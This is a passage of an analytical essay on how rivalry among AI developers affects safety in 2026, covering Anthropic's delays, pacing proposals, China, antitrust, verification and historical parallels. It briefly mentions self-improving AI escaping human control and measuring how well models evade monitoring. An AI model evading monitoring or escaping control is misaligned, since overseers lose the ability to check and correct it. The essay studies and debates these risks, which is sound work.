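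The number of days a company spends testing is also a poor measure of how careful it is. In its first year under its policy, Anthropic had to run a full set of tests every three months, but it found that this schedule favoured frequent tests over thorough ones and lengthened the interval to six months. In 2026 it described a more serious problem with a long laboratory trial it had supported, which tested whether its models help people with dangerous biology. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. A company could therefore give its testers all the time they asked for and still learn mostly about its previous model, unless it also delayed the next one.

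### Delays and restricted releases

Companies have also held models back to their own disadvantage. In 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic had an early version of Claude ready but kept it private, partly to continue safety work and partly to avoid setting off a race. ChatGPT's release that November set off a race anyway. When Anthropic released Claude the following March, OpenAI already had the best-known chatbot in the world. Anthropic's decision to wait may have delayed the race by some months. The restricted release of Mythos Preview in spring 2026 accomplished more, because a short delay gave some software companies enough time to repair their systems.

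Anthropic's latest delays began in autumn 2026. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The delay helped Anthropic find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic also held back full internal use of one model and, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), paused the general release of new advanced models.

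Moving staff is harder to dismiss as publicity. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, mainly from teams that train and run its models, and was moving over 100 more. In many of the formal models, safety and speed compete for the same resources, and Anthropic shifted some of its resources from speed to safety. But only Anthropic knows what its schedule would otherwise have been, so outsiders can't easily check how much time it gave up.

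Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one keeps a new model from being put to work on its successors immediately.

A 14-day wait would slow the company down only a little, because its researchers could keep using the old model. Suppose the new model makes research 25% faster. During the wait, researchers would do 1/1.25, or 80%, of the work they could have done with the new model, so they would lose 20% of 14 days, or 2.8 days of progress. With a 90-day wait, they would lose 18 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the losses would be 7 and 45 days. The wait may be more useful as an inspection period, since researchers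 have two weeks to look for faults before a model can pass them on to its successor, although some faults take longer to appear.

Anthropic's shares, which had been listed on 19 November, rose by about 7% when the market opened after Amodei announced the delay. This is encouraging but weak evidence that shareholders do not always demand speed, because it covers only one morning's trading. Nolan describes rumours from the previous weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, so investors may have been relieved to hear that no incident was behind the delay.

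Companies can also keep promises that carry no penalty for breaking them. In February Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal in October, using an automated system. Competition evidently leaves room for safety work that improves a safeguard without holding back a model.

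### Is there a race to the top?

Amodei argues for building dangerous technology carefully because good practices spread to other companies, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and they may have to match its practices to attract the best staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, but considers the Race to the Top a powerful way to counteract it.

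The best evidence for Amodei's view is the spread of safety frameworks. OpenAI published its first framework three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind followed five months after that. Some companies also introduced filters like Anthropic's, which are meant to block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union then built on the frameworks in laws or official codes. This last step may be the most important, because a law also applies to companies that would never have copied a rival.

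It is hard to say how much of this Anthropic caused. Governments were also asking for such plans, and 16 companies promised to publish them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The practices that spread fastest were also fairly cheap. Anthropic says its current safeguards came at a reasonable cost but that this may not hold at higher levels.

If Anthropic's example can raise standards at other companies, its decision to drop its promise to pause could lower them, as Williams and Freund fear. Anyone who credits Anthropic with the spread of frameworks should also blame it if other companies follow that decision.

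Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks the race to the top works best when a company leads, though it also works to some extent when the company is behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and the other towards superintelligence. He regards even Anthropic's practices as woefully inadequate, so he thinks the improvement in practices doesn't justify the faster race to superintelligence. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a safety practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give its competitors a false idea of what recruits want.

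The 14-day wait is a fairly good test of whether there is a race to the top, because it slows Anthropic down and the company adopted it voluntarily. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind adopted a similar wait before any law required it, and kept it when a rival was about to overtake them, that would be good evidence for such a race. The evidence would be stronger if they also said they had lost recruits over the issue. If nobody follows and Anthropic quietly drops the wait, that would be evidence against Amodei's view. Even if other companies did follow, that would not settle whether the good done by Anthropic's example outweighs the danger added by its speed, since nobody can observe a world in which the company never existed.

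### The accusation that Anthropic is unsafe

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's stock market debut, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says that the company uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, has quietly weakened its promises, and has lobbied for rules that serve its own interests.

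*AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter, reports over 1,000 signatories within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included Nobel laureates and long-standing critics of AI companies, but also people who want AI to advance quickly. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) mentions Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster development under the name Beff Jezos. Several signatories run AI companies. People with such different views can agree that Anthropic's image is misleading, but they may not agree on what the company should do instead.

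The accusation that promises were quietly weakened is largely correct, but Anthropic announced the biggest change and explained it at length. Anthropic is also racing while warning of the danger, as charged, but this does not prove bad faith. In several of the formal models, a developer that fears a catastrophe still does better by racing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, similarly said that his former colleagues understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe no rival would be as responsible (Fortune, 2026).

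The statement is weakest where it compares Anthropic with other developers. It singles out Anthropic because no other developer presents itself so strongly as a safety company. That is a reasonable ground for accusing Anthropic of hypocrisy, but the statement gives no evidence that Anthropic is more dangerous than its rivals. The Future of Life Institute had given Anthropic the highest grade of any developer that summer, though even the most careful company in an industry can be unsafe.

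Anthropic had already answered similar criticism in September. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson who said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei answers the central charge without naming the statement. He writes that the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Nolan presents his proposed waiting period as a response to some of the critics' concerns about self-improving AI. The 14-day version is unlikely to satisfy them, since over 100 protesters outside Anthropic's offices on the day of the listing had demanded a ban.

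### What aviation shows about rivalry and safety

Boeing's 737 MAX is a well-documented case of competition making a product less safe. In 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular airliner with more efficient engines. The next summer American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, prepared to order large numbers of Airbus aircraft. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aeroplane but quickly decided to fit new engines to the 737 instead.

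The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push its nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and Boeing did not describe it in the pilots' manual. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with the A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. The committee also blamed the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees.

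Competition alone does not explain the MAX crashes. Airbus developed the A320neo under the same rivalry, and no comparable fault has brought one down. Airlines and manufacturers have also competed fiercely for decades while flying became much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found in a 2024 study that a passenger's risk of being killed fell 39-fold, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, even though the later period includes both MAX crashes.

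Part of the explanation is that aviation rules bind all the competitors. No manufacturer can sell an airliner without a regulator's approval, and independent investigators publish the causes of crashes so everyone can learn from them. The Boeing 737 MAX shows that this protection can fail when a regulator depends on the manufacturer for information. An AI regulator would be prone to the same failure, since developers employ many of the people who understand their models best.

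The aviation industry also had time to learn. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if left unfixed, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came less than five months later. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days, and American airlines could not fly it again for 20 months. Nobody could withdraw an AI model from use in the same way once other people had copied it.

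## Proposals for buying time, and whether rivalry defeats them

AI developers have no common rule like the one that binds aircraft manufacturers, but in 2026 several asked for one. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### From an open letter to an outline of a law

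On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter to the US government. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), they wanted help building the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary, but did not ask for an immediate one. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which was easy to do because it places no limits on them.

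Amodei's September plan went further. In its first step, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, the same kind of access as its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its promises, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

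The first step matters most, because no company will trust a rival's promise to slow down if nobody can check whether the rival keeps it. This step is also the easiest, and Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. But evaluators can reassure rivals only if they are allowed to publish what they find, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's best evidence.

In November Amodei outlined a US law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a power to control the pace of frontier AI development. The speed limit would make his recommended wait of 60 to 90 days compulsory. The government could also block training that looked too risky.

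Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Their prospects may improve in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Democratic leaders have joined calls for a law, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that President Trump has dismissed such calls. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so a law would need either Trump's consent or many Republican votes.

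### Limits on computing power and on automated research

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example Gan used, has published more detailed plans. In the more ambitious one, *AI 2040: Plan A*, countries agree to pace AI together before any of them seriously regulates its own companies. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggests instead that the United States could regulate its own companies first and then try to extend its rules to other countries. It offers four options.

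The simplest proposal is a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their computing power to serve customers. It would be easy to enforce, but nobody could train anything, including safer models, so the group regards it as a stopgap.

Under the second option, companies would have to devote, for example, at least 70% of their computing power to customers and 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. In Gan's model, developers start with 50% for capability research, and quadrupling that computing power doubles the pace of research. A cut to 5% in that model would slow research to about 32% of its former speed. The slowdown would fade as total computing power grew. If the total doubled every six months, 5% of the new total would equal the original 50% after about 20 months. Lifland and colleagues would therefore have the government measure capabilities and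 adjust the percentages.

A company could cheat by labeling capability research as safety research. Auditors would struggle to tell the two apart, so the group would make companies publish all the code and results from the 25%, with few exceptions. Rivals could then use any capability discoveries published this way.

The third option resembles Amodei's speed limit but is much stricter. Companies could automate their research only with models that had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. If a company finished a new model every 90 days, a 90-day wait would keep its researchers one model behind, and a nine-month wait would keep them three behind.

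| Wait before using a new model for research | Speed of research, compared with no wait |
|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's own rule) | 97% |
| 60 days | 87% |
| 90 days | 80% |
| 9 months | 51% |

These numbers are invented and don't account for slower research also delaying the next model. But they suggest that Amodei's proposed law would slow research only modestly, while the AI Futures Project's version would roughly halve its speed.

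The last option is a limit on risk itself, enforced by independent assessors. Lifland and colleagues consider this the ideal system because it would reward a company for choosing a safer design, but they admit that it would take longer to prepare and depend on subjective judgements. Their example limit of 1% existential risk a month is very loose, since it would allow about 11% in a year.

### A limit on capability

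Altman and Brockman would limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limit would rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. They argue that careful companies need shared rules so that they don't fall behind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

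They do suggest a yardstick, which Pachocki had proposed a week earlier. Language models read text in small pieces called tokens, and during pretraining they learn to predict each token from the ones before it. If a model gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The model's average loss over a long text is its log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, and its *perplexity* is *e* raised to that average. Lower values of both mean better predictions. A log-perplexity of 0.7 is a perplexity of about 2, meaning the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

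In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that progress in prediction underlies most progress in AI. He expects new transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test, but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a common limit until they have reached a specific goal in understanding and monitoring AI.

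They may not have long to negotiate one. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's figure fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 would take 11 months at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one.

Loss is also hard to compare across companies. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their average losses are 0.70 and 0.54, so the second seems to have passed a limit of 0.70 that the first has only just reached. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this, and OpenAI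 employees replied that such adjustments are easy. But OpenAI's published scores are also measured on its own private code, so a common limit would need a shared test that no company had trained on.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in return on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. First, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores much lower, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have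 stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it is the weaker model.

Second, a company could make its loss look worse while barely reducing its model's abilities. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely than pretraining to lead models astray. He would also track how capable models are after all training, how well they evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

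Kaplan's objections rule out perplexity as the only limit, but they are weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which includes "other measurements". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that perplexity can be useful even before companies can compare their scores, since a sudden fall in one company's score shows that its progress is speeding up. It is also encouraging that two fierce rivals published data they would normally keep secret, though neither has agreed to stop at any particular score.

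Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, raises a deeper objection that applies to every limit on finished models. He argues that researchers would keep discovering better algorithms while obeying the limit. The unused discoveries would accumulate, and anyone who stole them could leap ahead. He would rather limit computing power.

### A worldwide halt

Yudkowsky and Soares consider all these schemes too weak, because they leave companies free to approach a capability that nobody can survive. In their book they call for a treaty that would stop every country from developing more capable AI. Owners of powerful AI chips would have to keep them where international inspectors could monitor them. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a cautious threshold of eight of the best chips of 2024. They would also ban research into more efficient methods of building AI, because such methods could make even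 small collections of chips dangerous. If a country secretly built a large data centre and ignored warnings, other countries would have to be willing to destroy the data centre, even if the country that built it had nuclear weapons.

This is the most demanding proposal, but its proponents argue that a country would gain nothing by breaking the treaty, because the superintelligence it built would kill its own people too. Rivalry defeats the halt only if some government disagrees, and at present most governments probably do. A government that thought superintelligence had a 5% chance of killing everyone might see the treaty as an opportunity to build it while its rivals obeyed.

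### The White House Accord

So far, the leading American developers have accepted much less. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Amodei says the Accord also recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

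None of this limits how fast the companies may develop AI. The commitments could still help with a later slowdown, because auditors who already know a company well could check whether it was keeping to a limit. Altman hopes that discussion of perplexity will become part of the standards the companies agreed to develop.

The Accord's voluntary status may matter less than it seems. Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June and then restricted OpenAI's too. A company that broke its promises to the White House might reasonably worry that the government would restrict its next release. These actions also support Lifland and colleagues' claim that the US government could slow the companies today with little preparation. But a president could use this power to punish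 a company for other reasons.

The proposals give rivals very different opportunities to cheat:

| Proposal | Who must obey | How others could notice a breach | What a cheat gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | Frontier developers under US law | Embedded evaluators see which models researchers use | Research up to 25% faster, in the example above |
| Fixed shares of computing power | Frontier developers under US law | Auditors check the chips, and anyone can read the published code | Research about three times as fast |
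| Limit based on perplexity | Developers that agree to it | Undecided | A stronger model that appears to obey the limit |
| Worldwide halt | Every country | Inspectors track chips and data centres | Dominance, or extinction |
| White House Accord | Companies that signed | Outside auditors | Lower costs, but no permission to go faster, since there is no speed limit |

### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

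Even a perfectly enforced American law would not apply in China. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the Chinese companies would eventually overtake them. The world would then face much the same danger from systems that Americans could not regulate, and an authoritarian government might use those systems to dominate other countries. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leader can shape the rules. This objection is serious, and people can sincerely raise it out of concern for safety as well as a desire to win.

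How much it matters depends on the size of the lead. By Epoch AI's scores, Moonshot's models have recently been about five to seven months behind the best American ones. That comparison covers only released models, and American companies have stronger unreleased ones, so the true lead may be larger.

The gap in computing power looks wider. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest, had only about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest in the world. This compares individual data centres rather than countries, but it suggests that a Chinese company would find it hard to take the lead quickly. American export controls aim to keep it that way. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told a US Senate committee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor in whether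 China catches up (Chhabra, 2025).

Suppose American companies are *L* months ahead and slow to a fraction *f* of their current speed, while Chinese companies continue at the old American speed. The lead shrinks by 1 − *f* months every month, so it lasts *L*/(1 − *f*) months. By then, the Americans have fallen behind their original schedule by

(1 − *f*) × *L*/(1 − *f*) = *L* months.

A six-month lead therefore allows six months of delay, whether the companies take it as one pause or spread it over years. With the 90-day wait in the earlier example, research runs at 80% of full speed, so the lead lasts 30 months. With the nine-month wait, it lasts about a year.

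But Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese companies *distil* American models, training their own on the answers, and they could steal algorithms or whole models. There would be less to copy if American companies made less progress. If a share *q* of Chinese progress comes from American work and slows with it, the lead shrinks by only (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*) a month, and the total delay it allows rises to *L*/(1 − *q*).

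| Share of Chinese progress that comes from American work | Delay that a six-month lead pays for |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| One third | 9 months |
| Half | 12 months |
| Three quarters | 24 months |

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. On these assumptions, the United States could delay that long by itself without falling behind only if at least half of Chinese progress came from copying, and even then it would have no lead left. Nobody has measured that share. Chinese researchers also publish important work of their own, so I would not base a policy on the bottom row.

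Amodei wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, a security measure that would help the United States keep its lead. But if Chinese companies could no longer copy American work, an American slowdown would no longer slow them. Security is still worth having, especially during a slowdown, because it would protect the stock of unused discoveries that worries Stein-Perlman.

The China objection is therefore a much stronger argument against a long American halt than against a modest limit on the pace of AI development. The United States would probably need China's agreement to gain more than about a year.

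### What China might accept

Neither the Chinese nor the US government joined the September call for pacing. Later that month, during a Chinese state visit to the United States, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline cannot slow AI development, but it could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, and the officials who run it would get used to sharing awkward information.

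Earlier contacts were also modest. China signed the declaration at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Some prominent Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they and Western colleagues declared that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. This is close to the principle behind Amodei's speed limit.

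China would have good reason to refuse a simple freeze, which would keep it behind. Amodei's plan would be especially hard for China to accept because it combines cooperation on safety with continued export controls. An agreement might have to let China partly catch up, or offer it something else of value, such as access to the benefits of American AI.

The chance of an agreement depends largely on whether the governments believe that the first country to reach AGI wins everything. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises this belief, which it describes as widespread among American policymakers and think tanks. If the belief is wrong, a few months' lead is worth much less than people in Washington assume, and both countries can be more patient. An agreement would be harder to reach, but far more valuable, if the belief is right.

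### Antitrust law

American law normally forbids competitors to agree to produce less, and an agreement to delay better AI models looks rather similar. Good intentions may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unsafe.

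On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). This may be hard to prove, because companies are generally allowed to lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. But the case gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing any details of a slowdown.

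Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce survey in November also opposed a formal exemption, but they welcomed guidance from regulators.

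Antitrust law is a much bigger obstacle to a private deal than to a public rule. If Congress ordered every developer to wait 90 days, obeying would not be a conspiracy. Companies can also slow down, publish their perplexity scores and let evaluators in without making any agreement with each other. The law mainly blocks the quickest route, a private agreement among a few company heads, and there are good reasons not to want them to have that power anyway.

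### The charge of protectionism

Like David Sacks, Karpf suspects regulatory capture, noting that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion when Amodei called for a slowdown. If progress slowed while Anthropic was ahead, the company could sell the best product for longer.

Rules differ in how much they burden leading companies relative to smaller ones. Anthropic could easily afford a $10 million audit that would ruin a start-up, so audits should apply only to companies that train the most powerful models. Requiring companies to wait before using new models for research would slow the leader more than its rivals, because it would be delaying use of the best model. Limits on total computing power would also mainly constrain the largest companies.

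A proposal can serve both its backers and the public, so showing that its backers would gain does not show that the public would lose. A sensible response is not to let those who stand to gain write the details. Karpf mainly objects to letting the AI industry police itself, which is an argument for public regulation, not for leaving the race alone.

### Checking that rivals comply

Some of what a slowdown would limit is easy to monitor. The largest AI data centres use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph them. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments could keep track of most new ones. It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing. A data centre that serves customers by day could train a new model at night, and satellites cannot detect an improved algorithm.

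Inspectors inside companies would see far more. Rival states have accepted similar inspections before. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. They checked what left the gates without learning every secret inside. Inspectors at AI companies would need to know more, because a model can be sent out over a network, and each side would fear that the other's inspectors were stealing its methods.

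Researchers are developing devices that could verify how much computing a data centre does, and of what kind, without revealing the model. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the government speed up this work and that Congress give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. That is a tiny sum compared with what companies spend on data centres, and it could determine whether an agreement with China is possible.

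Verification only has to catch cheating before it brings a decisive advantage. A 90-day wait can tolerate some undetected violations, because each one gains a company only a few weeks, but a halt just short of superintelligence could tolerate hardly any.

### The pause that biologists agreed on

Rivals have occasionally paused dangerous research together. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, a new technique for combining genes from different species. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, until they understood the risks. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied, although some of them were competing for major discoveries. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched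 to the danger of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in 1976.

Asilomar shows that competitors can sometimes pause. The short voluntary pause was also useful because it gave people time to write rules, which the NIH could then enforce by withholding grants from those who broke them.

AI developers would find it harder to pause than the biologists did before the Asilomar conference. The biologists gave up only some experiments for about seven months, which left most of their careers and nearly all of their income unaffected. The biotechnology industry barely existed, and Genentech, one of its first companies, opened the year after Asilomar. AI companies have investors who expect a return on enormous data centres. The biologists also had a good idea of how to contain the danger, using sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to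 survive outside them, whereas nobody yet knows how to build the equivalent for a superintelligence.

The pause also did not reach everyone who mattered. Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar meeting, but in those same years their government was setting up a secret programme to make biological weapons using genetic engineering. In 1972 it had signed a treaty that banned such weapons but provided for no inspections.
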